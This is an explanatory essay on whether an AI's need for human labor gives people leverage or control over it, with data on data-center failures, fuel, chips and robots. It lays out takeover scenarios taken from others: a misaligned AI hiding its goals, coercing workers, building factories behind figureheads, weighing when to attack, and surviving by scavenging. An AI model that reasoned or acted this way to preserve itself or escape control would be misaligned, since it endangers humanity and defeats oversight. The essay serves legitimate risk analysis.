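# Does an AI's Dependence on Human Labor Give Humans Control over It?

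## What is the argument that an AI which needs humans can be controlled?

AI systems run on computer chips in data centers that people build, power and repair. Some writers argue that an AI that needs people to keep it running cannot turn against them without endangering itself, and that people can make it behave by threatening to stop work. Critics reply that this dependence does not give people control, or does so only until machines can do the work themselves. The dispute is older than computers and is now part of the wider debate over whether humans could keep control of AI systems much more capable than they are.

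Suppose a single AI system runs on most of the machines in a data center. Electricity reaches the building through several transformers, which step down the grid voltage, and one of them burns out, cutting power to a quarter of the machines. The AI can diagnose the fault from the machines that still work, order a replacement and book a crew. But neither the AI nor any robot on the site can lift the burned-out transformer off its concrete pad. If no technicians came for this failure or later ones, the AI would eventually stop running.

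This is dependence, which means that the AI would lose output, or stop running, without something that humans supply. Dependence is a physical fact, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Leverage is the ability to change what the AI does by credibly threatening to withhold something it needs or to impose a cost on it. The technicians have leverage if they can threaten to leave the transformer broken until the AI drops some project, and the AI has reason to believe them. Control is the broader ability to correct, restrict or shut down the AI when its operators or a government decide to. A trade union, for example, can have a lot of leverage over a firm without controlling it.

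The operator is the company or agency that runs the AI and can physically switch it off. That ability gives the operator control even if robots do all the repairs, so the switch and the AI's need for human labor are separate safeguards. The need for labor matters most when the operator can't or won't use the switch, perhaps because the AI has copied itself onto machines the operator doesn't own, or because the operator earns too much from the AI to want it off. Any remaining control would then depend on the AI still needing human workers, such as electricians.

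People in this debate worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. They fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will, whether or not they kill anyone. AI would stop depending on humans entirely if it became self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, defined self-sufficient AI in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) as a population of AI systems that could survive and go on copying itself indefinitely without humans. The population includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots it would need. An AI that is able to run a power plant might therefore still depend on people because nobody has handed the plant over.

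### The inference, step by step

*The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on LessWrong (a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place), has the optimistic inference in about its plainest form. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. The AI needs human work to keep running.
2. Humans can withhold that work.
3. A capable AI would foresee that humans will withhold it if the AI turns against them.
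4. So the AI must accept human terms.

The post builds on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as staying in existence. Writers who worry about AI usually cite this as a reason for alarm, because an AI that aims to stay in existence may resist being switched off. The post argues instead that such an AI needs the people who supply its electricity. It adds that this dependence is one-sided, since humans can live without AI, and that a rational AI would understand that it has more to lose.

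The asymmetry may not last. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) expected society to rely more on AI systems as these took over more jobs, until the systems became very hard to replace even if they stopped obeying. AIs may also stop needing humans. The post's writer agreed in the comments that this will happen at some point, and compared AIs to children who grow independent of their parents. So the inference holds at best for a limited period, and people disagree by decades about its length.

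The argument also assumes that the AI cares about later consequences. An AI that cares only about the next hour has no reason to mind that the grid will fail next month. The AI must also believe that it depends on people. If it needed them but wrongly thought it could manage alone, the threat of losing their help would not deter it.

The word "terms" in the last step can refer to two different conclusions. The weak one is that the AI needs to keep its human maintainers alive. The strong one is that humans control the AI, meaning they can correct it, restrict it or shut it down, and it accepts this because it would otherwise lose their work. It is easy to treat the weak conclusion as if it established the strong one, and the LessWrong post does this when it goes from the claim that exterminating humanity would be suicide for the AIs to the claim that they will cooperate.

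The weak conclusion requires much less, because it doesn't assume that humans can withhold their work. If every power-line worker died tonight, the grid would start to fail even if nobody noticed that an AI was misaligned, made a threat or organized a strike. The strong conclusion depends entirely on humans being able to withhold their work, because it is meant for cases where the workers are alive and still working, and something has to make them stop.

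That leaves many possible outcomes in which people survive and keep working but are not in charge. A commenter on the post argued that a world in which AI keeps humans as slaves or livestock to service its machines is still a catastrophe. Another noted that humans depend on animals, most of which are now in farms. Under the definition above, such a world counts as an AI takeover even though the AI still depends on its human workers.

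### What withholding requires

The premise "Humans can withhold that work" describes humanity as a single agent. Critics argue that the work gives humans leverage only if the people doing it know what they are serving, agree that it should be stopped, and can withhold their work together.

A crew that replaces a transformer has a work order from a utility or a contractor. To use the job as leverage, its members would have to know that the electricity feeds an AI and that this AI has gone wrong. A misaligned AI that expected resistance would have an obvious motive for keeping that from them. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* imagines such an AI deciding to have people build its power generation, memory and chips while they believe the whole thing was their own idea. The monologue is invented, so it isn't evidence, but it illustrates why the builders themselves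 would need to know. A few alarmed researchers are not enough if the builders never hear their warnings or don't connect them with their own jobs.

Even if the crew does know, its members may still like the AI, need the wages, doubt the warnings, or think a rival's AI would be worse. For their labor to give humans control, enough of the people whose work matters must want this AI stopped badly enough to act. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee granted that an AI might one day make all of a society's high-level decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces did the physical work as instructed. He did not think people would put up with it, and said he hoped they wouldn't. That is a prediction about what people would be willing to do, and the AI's need for their labor does not make it true.

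Workers would also have to act together for a refusal to give them control. If one crew refuses, the contractor can send another. Enough of the people who could do the job have to refuse, for long enough that the AI runs out of spare parts and substitutes. An optimist can answer that this doesn't take a general strike, because it is enough for people to refuse at one link that the AI cannot replace. In either case, it matters how many people the AI needs. Cotra pointed out in the same debate that once an AI population needs only hundreds or thousands of humans, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain it. She guesses that it would need tens of millions today. A workforce of that size would be hard for an AI to coerce or win over, but its members would also find it hard to act together.

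### How the debate developed

*Darwin Among the Machines*, the oldest version of the argument, is a letter that Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius" and published in The Press, a Christchurch, New Zealand newspaper, in June 1863. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. But he did not think this dependence would keep humans in control, and he was just as sure that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". The dependence might also end, he wrote, since machines might learn to reproduce by themselves and people would be eager to help them do it. He closed by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and added that if anyone objected that this was impossible, it would show that human servitude had already begun.

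Butler returned to the theme nine years later in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, where he described people who accept this future because the machines will "rule us with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us".

Kaj Sotala had trouble finding modern defenders of this argument while working on the first version of his survey with Roman Yampolskiy, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2013). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. In a LessWrong thread, *Wanted*, Sotala asked readers for sources for a category he called "They Will Need Us". He had two, including Butler. He wanted arguments that an AI would lose something irreplaceable if it destroyed humanity. He set aside the economic argument that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by killing them, because he already had enough citations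 for it.

One reader answered that superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) would preserve humans to study them for clues about aliens they might meet. Another, who had interviewed the novelist Vernor Vinge, recalled two reasons he gave: it is very hard to get rid of every dependency, and humans are a kind of backup, since they would build up to intelligent machines again if the existing ones disappeared. Neither reader was thinking mainly of humans doing repairs. A third objected that citing a text from 1863 made the position look like a straw man. The most useful comment for the question of control was an aside that an AI needing humans is not the same as a good outcome. The journal version of the survey had no "They Will Need Us" heading in its section on reasons to do nothing about the risk.

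The argument came back in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". He rejected the argument's first step, that the AI would need humans, because he thought a sufficiently capable AI could without difficulty reach a point where it no longer needed human infrastructure. Although he expected any dependence to be brief, his scenario still includes some laboratory work by a person who does not know that the request comes from an AI, and so cannot refuse it for that reason.

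The research group AI Impacts answered that an AI which killed everyone in this way would probably doom itself, because nobody would be left to run the grid or make chips. It was more cautious about whether an AI might instead enslave or persuade the workers it needs. It said an AI could do so if it got all the relevant people to cooperate, which looks much harder than winning over a small, selected group. Yudkowsky's side has not changed its position. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, argues that almost no problem benefits from human involvement once a superintelligence is working on it.

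Cotra's January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, shifted the argument from extinction to takeover. She accepted that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would die out too. But she wrote that AIs might plausibly seize power and "maintain robust control" while they still needed people for essential physical work. They might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked. She offered this as a possibility and did not argue for it at length. If she is right, the fact that an AI still needs human workers does not prove that it hasn't already taken over.

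Some people want to keep AI dependent on human labor. Lee observed in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. A reader responded that governments should consider banning robots that can do such work, partly so that computers continue to need people to maintain them. Such a ban would keep repair crews employed, but it would give them leverage over the AI only if they were willing, at some point, to refuse to make repairs.

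## What human work do AI systems need, and how long could they run without it?

If every repair crew stopped work, the AI systems they serve would still be running the next day. How much longer they lasted would depend on the kind of work that had stopped. A data center without grid electricity has minutes of battery power and perhaps a few days of diesel, while one that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years. An AI that would shut down within days has to respond to a refusal at once, but one that could run for years has time to look for other workers or build robots.

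### Inside the data center

Few people work in a finished data center. Industry representatives told JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, that a typical 250,000-square-foot building may have about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. Larger sites employ more. Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* lists 200 expected permanent jobs at a 500-megawatt Google campus in Kansas City and roughly 800 at Microsoft's two new data centers in Wisconsin. Oracle (2026) claims more than a thousand workers at a typical AI site, though it was arguing that data centers are good for local employment. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, an independent study, compares American labor markets that got a large data center with ones where the developer canceled, and estimates a much smaller gain of roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county.

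Some of these people look after chillers, generators and backup batteries, and others replace failed servers. Software already does some of this work. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training run on about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. The run suffered 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day if each server held the usual eight GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. Automated systems often restarted the training without trouble, but restarting on healthy machines doesn't repair the broken ones. In the cluster of about 2,000 AI chips that *SIGMA* (2025) describes, repair time depended mainly on when an outside servicing company could do the work.

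Without human repairs, a data center might lose half its machines in anywhere from about one year to more than seven, based on reported failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that share of the surviving machines failed permanently each month, half would be gone after about 14 months at the higher rate and 34 months at the lower one. Some of those failures could presumably be fixed without a technician, so the decline might be slower. SpaceDaily reports a 9% annual failure rate from a Meta study. At that rate, losing half the machines would take more than seven years.

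Evidence from older machines also favors the longer estimates. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Sean Goedecke cites Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years, and between 60% and 90% or more survived six, depending on their position. AI chips draw more power than Titan's did, so they may wear out faster. Goedecke traces the popular claim that AI chips last three years at most to a single anonymous source quoted in a tweet.

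These figures all assume that the rest of the building keeps working. A failed chiller or transformer can shut down hundreds of servers at once. Data centers keep duplicate units, but an unattended site would eventually run out of them. Such failures would probably stop the site before its chips wore out. It is hard to say how soon, because operators have no reason to test this by leaving a working data center unattended.

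### Electricity and fuel

When grid power fails, batteries power the data center until diesel generators take over. The batteries last about one to thirty minutes, and five minutes is increasingly the default in large new data centers (jasonagee, *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*). That is normally more than enough, because diesel generators often start within 10 to 20 seconds (UTA, *Diesel Generators*).

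After that, the limit is fuel. The Uptime Institute, whose ratings many data centers follow, requires at least 12 hours' worth, as Mission Critical reported. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* says most facilities store about 48 hours' worth, and Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* gives an upper figure of 96 hours. So a site that lost both grid power and fuel deliveries would last about half a day to four days. Enchanted Rock, which sells gas generators and so has a reason to stress the drawbacks of diesel, calculates that a 500-megawatt site would burn about 870,000 gallons a day. Such a site would depend heavily on tanker drivers during a long outage, but hardly at all while the grid was up.

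Someone with access to a breaker can cut power to a data center in seconds, but a strike by line crews would work much more slowly, because undamaged lines keep carrying electricity. With access to the control systems, an AI might take over much of the monitoring and dispatching that people do at screens, but it couldn't put a fallen line back up. A bad storm might cut off a data center in the first week of a strike, or a mild season might pass with little damage. If power plant staff also walked out, the supply could fail much sooner.

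Spare parts can matter more than crews. *The Machine Behind AI*, an anonymous website and therefore weak evidence, puts the wait for a new transformer at 128 to 144 weeks. If that is about right, a site that lost a transformer and had no spare could wait more than two years even if everyone cooperated. The people who build transformers could lengthen that wait by stopping work, but this would not affect an AI until a transformer broke.

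### Chips, chipmaking machines and raw materials

Stopping chip production would hurt a growing AI long before it hurt one that only had to keep running, because installed chips keep working after the factories that made them close. Chips also stay useful for longer than their age suggests. Fortune (2025) cites analysts at Alpine Macro, who said that better software can make a five-year-old Nvidia A100 chip two to three times faster than when it was new, and that a larger number of old chips can often replace new ones for inference, the everyday work of answering queries.

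The helium shortage of 2026 gives some idea of how losing an input affects chip factories, which use helium to cool silicon wafers and find leaks. For many cooling jobs, they have no easy substitute. On February 28, Iranian strikes hit Qatar's Ras Laffan complex, and roughly 30% of the world's helium left the market within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Taiwan, home of the leading chipmaker TSMC, was badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, according to Hsiao (2026), *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

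The effects still took time to spread. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reported in March that many chipmakers would not feel the shortage immediately, although one American gas supplier had already told a customer to expect no more than half its usual helium. By the end of the month, a sales executive at VAT, a Swiss maker of semiconductor components, said the shortage was affecting production at his company and others (Reuters, *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say*, 2026). By mid-July, the United States had become the top source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). These countries could therefore buy helium elsewhere, which they could not have done if every producer had refused to sell, though they may not have received as much as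 before.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years. According to the post, ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers, and an advanced fab takes three to five years to build. If ASML's staff walked out, fabs could keep using their EUV machines until one needed a part or repair that only ASML could provide. The walkout would stop new fabs first, then reduce the output of existing ones, and only later leave data centers short of replacement chips.

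Mining is even further up the supply chain. In her January post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described what AIs would have to do to copy themselves without people, starting with digging high-purity quartz out of specialized mines and turning it into silicon wafers. If the quartz miners stopped, wafer makers would first use up their stocks, and then data centers would keep using the chips they had. How soon a halt in transport matters depends on the cargo, since a missed diesel delivery can matter within days and a missed ore shipment may not matter for years.

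### How soon each loss would hurt

The table lists these delays in order. The entries for line crews and cooling equipment are rough judgments, as neither is based on a measured figure.

| Work or supply that stops | Who provides it | What the AI falls back on | When a running AI is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power, and the generators fail to start | Power-plant and grid staff | Batteries | 1 to 30 minutes |
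| Grid power and diesel deliveries | Power-plant and grid staff, tanker drivers | Diesel stored on site | 12 to 96 hours |
| Repair of lines and substations | Line crews, transformer makers | Undamaged lines, spare transformers | Days to months, depending heavily on weather |
| Repair of cooling and electrical equipment on site | Part of a staff of about 50 per 250,000 square feet | Duplicate units | Unknown, probably before the chips wear out |
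| Repair of servers | The same staff and outside vendors | Surviving servers | Half lost in about 1 to 7 years |
| Chip fabrication | Fab workers, suppliers of gases and chemicals | Chips already installed | Years, though growth suffers much sooner |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML and its 5,000 or more suppliers | Machines already in fabs | Years, and later than a halt in fabrication |
| Mining and refining | Miners, refinery workers | Stocks of material, then installed chips | Years |

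If people refused to do the work near the top of the table, they could force an AI to change its behavior before it had time to adapt. If they refused the work near the bottom, the AI would have years to find substitutes, and perhaps to rebuild from scavenged parts. A slow loss could still deter an AI that cares a lot about growing or keeping up with a rival, but it is a poor way to quickly stop one that is already doing harm.

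### How many people does this take?

Cotra estimated that AI systems need tens of millions of people today, though she called this a guess. In her exchange with Lee, she asked for a detailed map of the whole production stack, showing what humans do, what robots do, and how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She wanted to track the number of people AIs need as it shrank. An online atlas by Globaia provides part of this map. It covers 109 stages of the AI supply chain and marks 32 of them as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. But it doesn't count the people working at each stage, and there seems to be no public count of the workers AI in particular requires in the grid, fabs, mines and transport.

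Brookings researchers assembled a dataset of about 1,500 American data centers. At 50 workers each, those would employ about 75,000 people. This is a rough estimate, since many of these data centers do no AI work and the dataset leaves out the rest of the world. But even a total several times larger would be only a few percent of the ten million people in Cotra's guess. If that guess is anywhere near right, nearly all of them work outside data centers, many in industries where a stoppage would take years to affect a running AI.

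The number of people an AI needs also depends on how much of itself it keeps running. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a median estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers, with very wide uncertainty. An AI that shrank to a small fraction of that size could fit into a few buildings with a few hundred staff. The chip industry could not shrink to match, because a fab that makes a handful of advanced chips needs much the same equipment as one that makes millions. So a small AI might run for years with very few people, then need a great many to replace its chips when they wore out.

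Cotra and Lee disagreed about whether the number of people AI systems need could ever fall to thousands in the long run. Cotra imagined millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with a few thousand people handling the remaining awkward tasks, as in today's most automated factories. Lee thought robots might do 99% of many jobs and still need a person for the rest, and that those people would have to be spread across the world. If a mine in Chile supplied something the AI needed, someone would have to be there. His other examples included climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect fiber-optic cables. He wasn't sure whether the total would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions, but he was sure it would be more than thousands.

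Lee's point about geography is strong if the AI needs today's global supply chain, but weaker if the AI only has to last a few years, since it could then do without the mine in Chile.

### When could machines take over the work?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years, and in January she wrote that it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement comes from different beliefs about robots.

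Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can adjust its grip very precisely, and he thinks robots are far from matching it. Cotra suspects that the robots' "brains" are the bigger obstacle, as she thinks they were for self-driving cars, and that better AI could make existing bodies much more useful. She conceded that she would want to know why robot hands are still poor, and whether $100 million would be enough to develop a great one. Lee conceded that if robots became cheap and reliable, people might redesign machines with bigger knobs to suit clumsy hands.

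He worries at least as much about repair. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless for most businesses, however well it performs until then. He pointed to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier but still haven't. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid that can do everything a human worker can and a fleet of 100 million or a billion.

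In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output has been doubling every six months. They warn against reading much into that trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Today's humanoids can't do much useful work.

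Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. The tightest bottleneck would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supplies would allow at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, and fewer if robots got more complicated hands. But suppliers could expand, and Denain and Rivière think factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output started from that higher range and then doubled every year, the world would have made 100 million humanoids by around 2034, six or seven years after the breakthrough, which is faster than Lee expects.

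But these robots would only add up to a workforce if they lasted. Once production levels off, the number of working robots is roughly yearly output multiplied by average working life. At 10 million robots a year, a ten-year life gives a fleet of 100 million, and a one-year life gives only 10 million. So the Epoch estimates weaken Lee's argument about manufacturing but not his argument about repair. They also assume the breakthrough in usefulness, which he doubts will come soon. The evidence on hands is mixed. Denain and Rivière note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers, which suggests that good software can make up for some bad hardware.

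AI systems also depend on tacit knowledge, which workers have but have not written down. Lee imagined every employee in the semiconductor industry vanishing while the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

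As some evidence for this, dnhkng claims in *The Silicon Leash* that in 2025 more than 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometer chips worked, against around 50% of Samsung's, even though both companies use ASML's equipment. The comparison is imperfect because Samsung's 3-nanometer process uses a different transistor design. The post also says that American engineers hired for TSMC's Arizona fab had to train in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months. That can support either side, since the manuals clearly didn't contain all the knowledge, but people who had it could teach newcomers enough in a year or so if they were willing to.

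Cotra answered that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before any crisis, because automating skilled fab work would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error, though it would do badly at first. Lee suspected that fabs had already automated most of their routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix machines when something went wrong. If so, the remaining jobs are those that depend most on tacit knowledge. Cotra replied that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so there will be strong pressure to automate those jobs too. Neither had figures on how automated TSMC is today, which is one of the things Cotra wants someone to map.

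### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra split the transition to self-sufficiency into three thresholds, whereas the term alone suggests that dependence ends on a particular day. Each threshold can apply to any industry, but she is most interested in AI research and AI production. She uses "AI production" to mean everything that goes into making and running AI systems, including chips, fabs, fab equipment and power plants.

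- Adequacy is the first time that removing all humans would cut output by less than 100%.
- Parity is the first time that removing the AIs would slow the industry down more than removing all the humans.
- Supremacy is the first time that removing the humans would increase output.

Suppose the whole stack makes 1,000 chips a day. Today, if every human stopped work for good, output would fall to zero. At adequacy, machines alone might make ten. If humans without AI could make 300, machines reach parity when they can make more than 300 on their own. They reach supremacy when they can make more than 1,000 on their own, because human involvement would then reduce output. Cotra compares this to chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a strong computer.

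She thinks AI research may already be close to adequacy and wouldn't be totally shocked if it had passed that point. AI production is further behind, since machines would have to master mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking. She expects production to reach adequacy fairly quickly once AI can learn new skills from much less data, because the remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

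An AI that has reached adequacy is not quite self-sufficient. If machines could make ten chips a day but fifty wore out, the AI population would still shrink toward extinction, though more slowly than if they made none. Even if machines could make all fifty, chip production would drop by 95% if people stopped working. Some dependence would therefore continue until supremacy. But once machines could replace their own losses, a refusal to work could make the AI smaller or slower but could no longer shut it down.

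People might not notice when that moment came. Cotra argues that no company would hand its research over to AIs as soon as they could barely manage it, so it would be hard to tell when they first could. The same is probably true of production. She expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still help in places, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are.

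## Does needing humans stop an AI from killing them?

An AI that wanted to keep running would have a strong reason not to kill everyone before machines could do all the work it needs. This limited conclusion doesn't depend on humans withholding anything, so the main doubts are about how long the AI could last alone and how much it would risk.

### The self-destruction argument

AI Impacts set out the argument in its reply to Yudkowsky, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world drastically. AI Impacts pointed out that both sides can lose a conflict, so the AI doesn't necessarily win if humans lose.

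AI Impacts granted that a very capable AI might work out how to run power plants and chip factories by itself, but argued that it couldn't be confident until it had tried. An AI that killed everyone before learning to make chips would therefore be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as human hands would help a lot, but they wouldn't guarantee success, since most people have such hands and still find skilled work hard to learn.

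The AI could test its replacements for human labor first, but AI Impacts thought people would be much more likely to notice this than to notice that the AI was lying about its goals. A chip factory or a private power grid is hard to hide. So the AI has to choose between running tests that might expose it and launching an attack it might not survive. AI Impacts also thought it would be obviously dangerous to ask an AI to show that it can rebuild itself, such as by designing self-replicating space probes.

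An AI may not need to hide its tests, which weakens the point about detection. In her January post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected AI companies, chip factories and their equipment makers to race to automate their work as soon as AI could do it. An AI that ran a chip factory for its owners would be practicing openly, and the owners would welcome each success. Cotra suggested watching for signs that a misaligned AI was moving toward self-sufficiency, but many of those signs would look like ordinary business.

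*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a more hostile way for an AI to stop needing humans. The AI first takes power in one country behind human figureheads. It then builds robots and chip factories there, largely underground, and attacks the rest of the world only when they are ready. The post includes a rough guess that the building might take around a year. That seems very fast, given that a single advanced chip factory now reportedly takes three to five years.

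*Why AI Won't Kill Us All* takes the argument from caution further. An AI that tried to list everything it needs to stay alive would start with data centers, power and cooling water, go on to the factories that make fans and cables, and eventually reach the people who guard a cobalt mine in the Congo. Each item depends on others, so the AI could never be sure the list was complete. On this view, it would be crazy for the AI to replace the whole system all at once, with no chance to test the plan, and much safer to keep humans happy.

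This is a good argument against replacing all human labor at once, but a much weaker one against replacing it one job at a time, because the AI could then discover a missing dependency while there were still people around to fix it. The argument also doesn't show that those people would be happy, since frightened people can still do work such as mining cobalt.

### Is waiting any safer?

Jim Babcock, who writes online as jimrandomh, argued in reply to someone who disagreed that an AI could attack before it had robot miners, truckers and road crews. He said it wouldn't need a chip factory on the day of the attack if it was confident that it could get one later. Refueling power plants could also wait, possibly for a long time, if data centers were the only places still using electricity. The AI could use the energy and materials that people had left behind.

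Babcock described the decision as a balance of risks. If the AI waits, humans might shut it down or launch a different misaligned AI. If it attacks, it might fail to build what it needs in time. As an invented example, suppose an AI that cares only about surviving sees a 30% chance of being destroyed if it waits. It should wait if it sees a 70% chance of being destroyed after an attack, but it should attack if better robots reduce that chance to 20%, even though it still isn't sure it can manage without people. AI Impacts gave good reasons to think attacking is risky, but that risk deters the AI only if waiting is less risky.

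Babcock was replying to someone who thought that waiting could be quite safe for an AI, because it could earn cryptocurrency, rent computers all over the world under a hidden identity and run unnoticed in the cloud. Babcock answered that another misaligned AI would probably take over all those computers and halt its rivals. If he is right, competition between AIs could lead one to attack early even if no human threatened it.

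If people rely on a reliable off switch as well as an AI's need for human labor, an attack is less likely to succeed, but waiting becomes more dangerous for an AI that expects them to use the switch. *Extinction Attacks*, a pseudonymous essay, recommends trying to make deals with humans more attractive to a misaligned AI than an attack, and keeping them that way indefinitely. It also recommends making failed attacks worse for the AI, for example with a policy of deleting every copy of an AI that attempts one.

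### Power without operators

A reader of AI Impacts complained that the post overstated the AI's difficulties because it never treated them as problems the AI would try to solve. The reader suggested asking what a human with as much influence as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized tech company could do to help an AI keep running without people. AIs might realistically have that much influence within a decade or two.

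The pseudonymous writer Gwern listed several such preparations in reply to a commenter who had argued that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI because the electricity would soon fail. An AI could stockpile energy or build its own power supply. It could shut down parts of the grid in a controlled way instead of letting all of it crash. A data center connected directly to a nuclear plant might not need the rest of the grid.

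Gwern argued that some power sources would outlast their operators even without preparation. Solar panels would keep working indefinitely, and so would radioisotope generators, which turn the heat of radioactive decay into electricity. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run by themselves for weeks or months. Gwern didn't think an AI would choose this if it had a better option, and compared it to chemotherapy, which nobody would want if they could avoid getting cancer.

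The commenter agreed that the power might last months, but still thought that even with ten thousand robots, the AIs would find it hard to survive more than a few years and eventually make new chips. Someone replied that "eventually" could mean centuries, because the AIs would have all the world's chips, including millions of new ones in warehouses.

Gwern gave no sources for how long the plants would run, and the power sources on the list differ in how much they can supply. The radioisotope generators on spacecraft produce a few hundred watts at most, while a single Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700. A nuclear plant or a large dam could supply a whole data center, but its automatic safety systems shut it down when something goes wrong, and someone or something then has to restart it. It might run for months or stop on the second day. An AI that had prepared for a shutdown would be much more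 likely to keep running than one that had not.

### One chip and two robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described an AI that would need no power plant. He was arguing with a commenter called Noosphere89, who thought that robots and solar-powered chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine that all humans die at once and leave behind an AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots remotely.

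The robots search the surrounding houses for suitable chips and solar panels, so that the AI can run more copies of itself, and for parts to build more robots. If one robot breaks, another repairs it. Byrnes said that solar cells can work for 30 years and that chips reportedly last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. He also noted that crude, fingerless robots built by students for $20,000 could vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when someone steered them remotely. That is some evidence that cheap robots are good enough for simple work if the AI can steer them as well as a person can.

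Byrnes accepted that it would take the AI a long time to make new chips, but he thought it could use a much simpler supply chain than today's. Companies designed the current one to keep costs down, which an AI with no competitors wouldn't have to do. It could draw the patterns on its chips with electron beams. Byrnes said this gives finer detail than ASML's EUV machines and takes far simpler equipment, but is much too slow to be commercial. An AI could make up for the slowness by filling warehouses with millions of electron-beam machines.

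Noosphere89 replied that the grid would collapse within days and power generators would break within weeks or months, so the AI would have no electricity for any of this. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. He admitted that home solar systems where he lives shut down when the grid does, but he thought a skilled engineer could get around this with car batteries, wire and the electronics already attached to the panels.

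Noosphere89 then conceded the off-grid case, having missed the assumption that the AI had its own solar power. Noosphere89 agreed that an AI like the one Byrnes described could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly, and would therefore be an existential threat if it were misaligned. Noosphere89 had been talking about AIs that run on the grid, and did not withdraw the claim that those would fail quickly.

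Noosphere89 also expected the first AI capable of transforming the world to need more computing power than Byrnes expected, which affects whether two robots could set up the equipment to run it. Byrnes thinks one chip or less might be enough to match a human. If solar panels average a fifth of their rated output, a 700-watt chip running day and night needs about 3.5 kilowatts of panels, or roughly nine ordinary panels, plus batteries. Two robots could perhaps manage that. An AI that needed 10,000 of these chips would need nearly 90,000 panels, as well as cooling and a fast network, and two robots would have little chance of setting all that up before something important broke.

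Nobody has tested anything like Byrnes's scenario, but it shows that an AI could survive without first replacing every miner and line worker, provided that it is small and patient and already has a few robots. A misaligned AI would have to be confident that it could survive this way before it attacked, though, and AI Impacts' warning about untested skills applies to scavenging as much as to chipmaking.

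An AI might also do without robots. In her debate with Lee, Cotra suggested that superintelligent systems could direct laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She found it hard to assign this a very low probability. Lee thought it might take decades.

### Which AIs would this deter?

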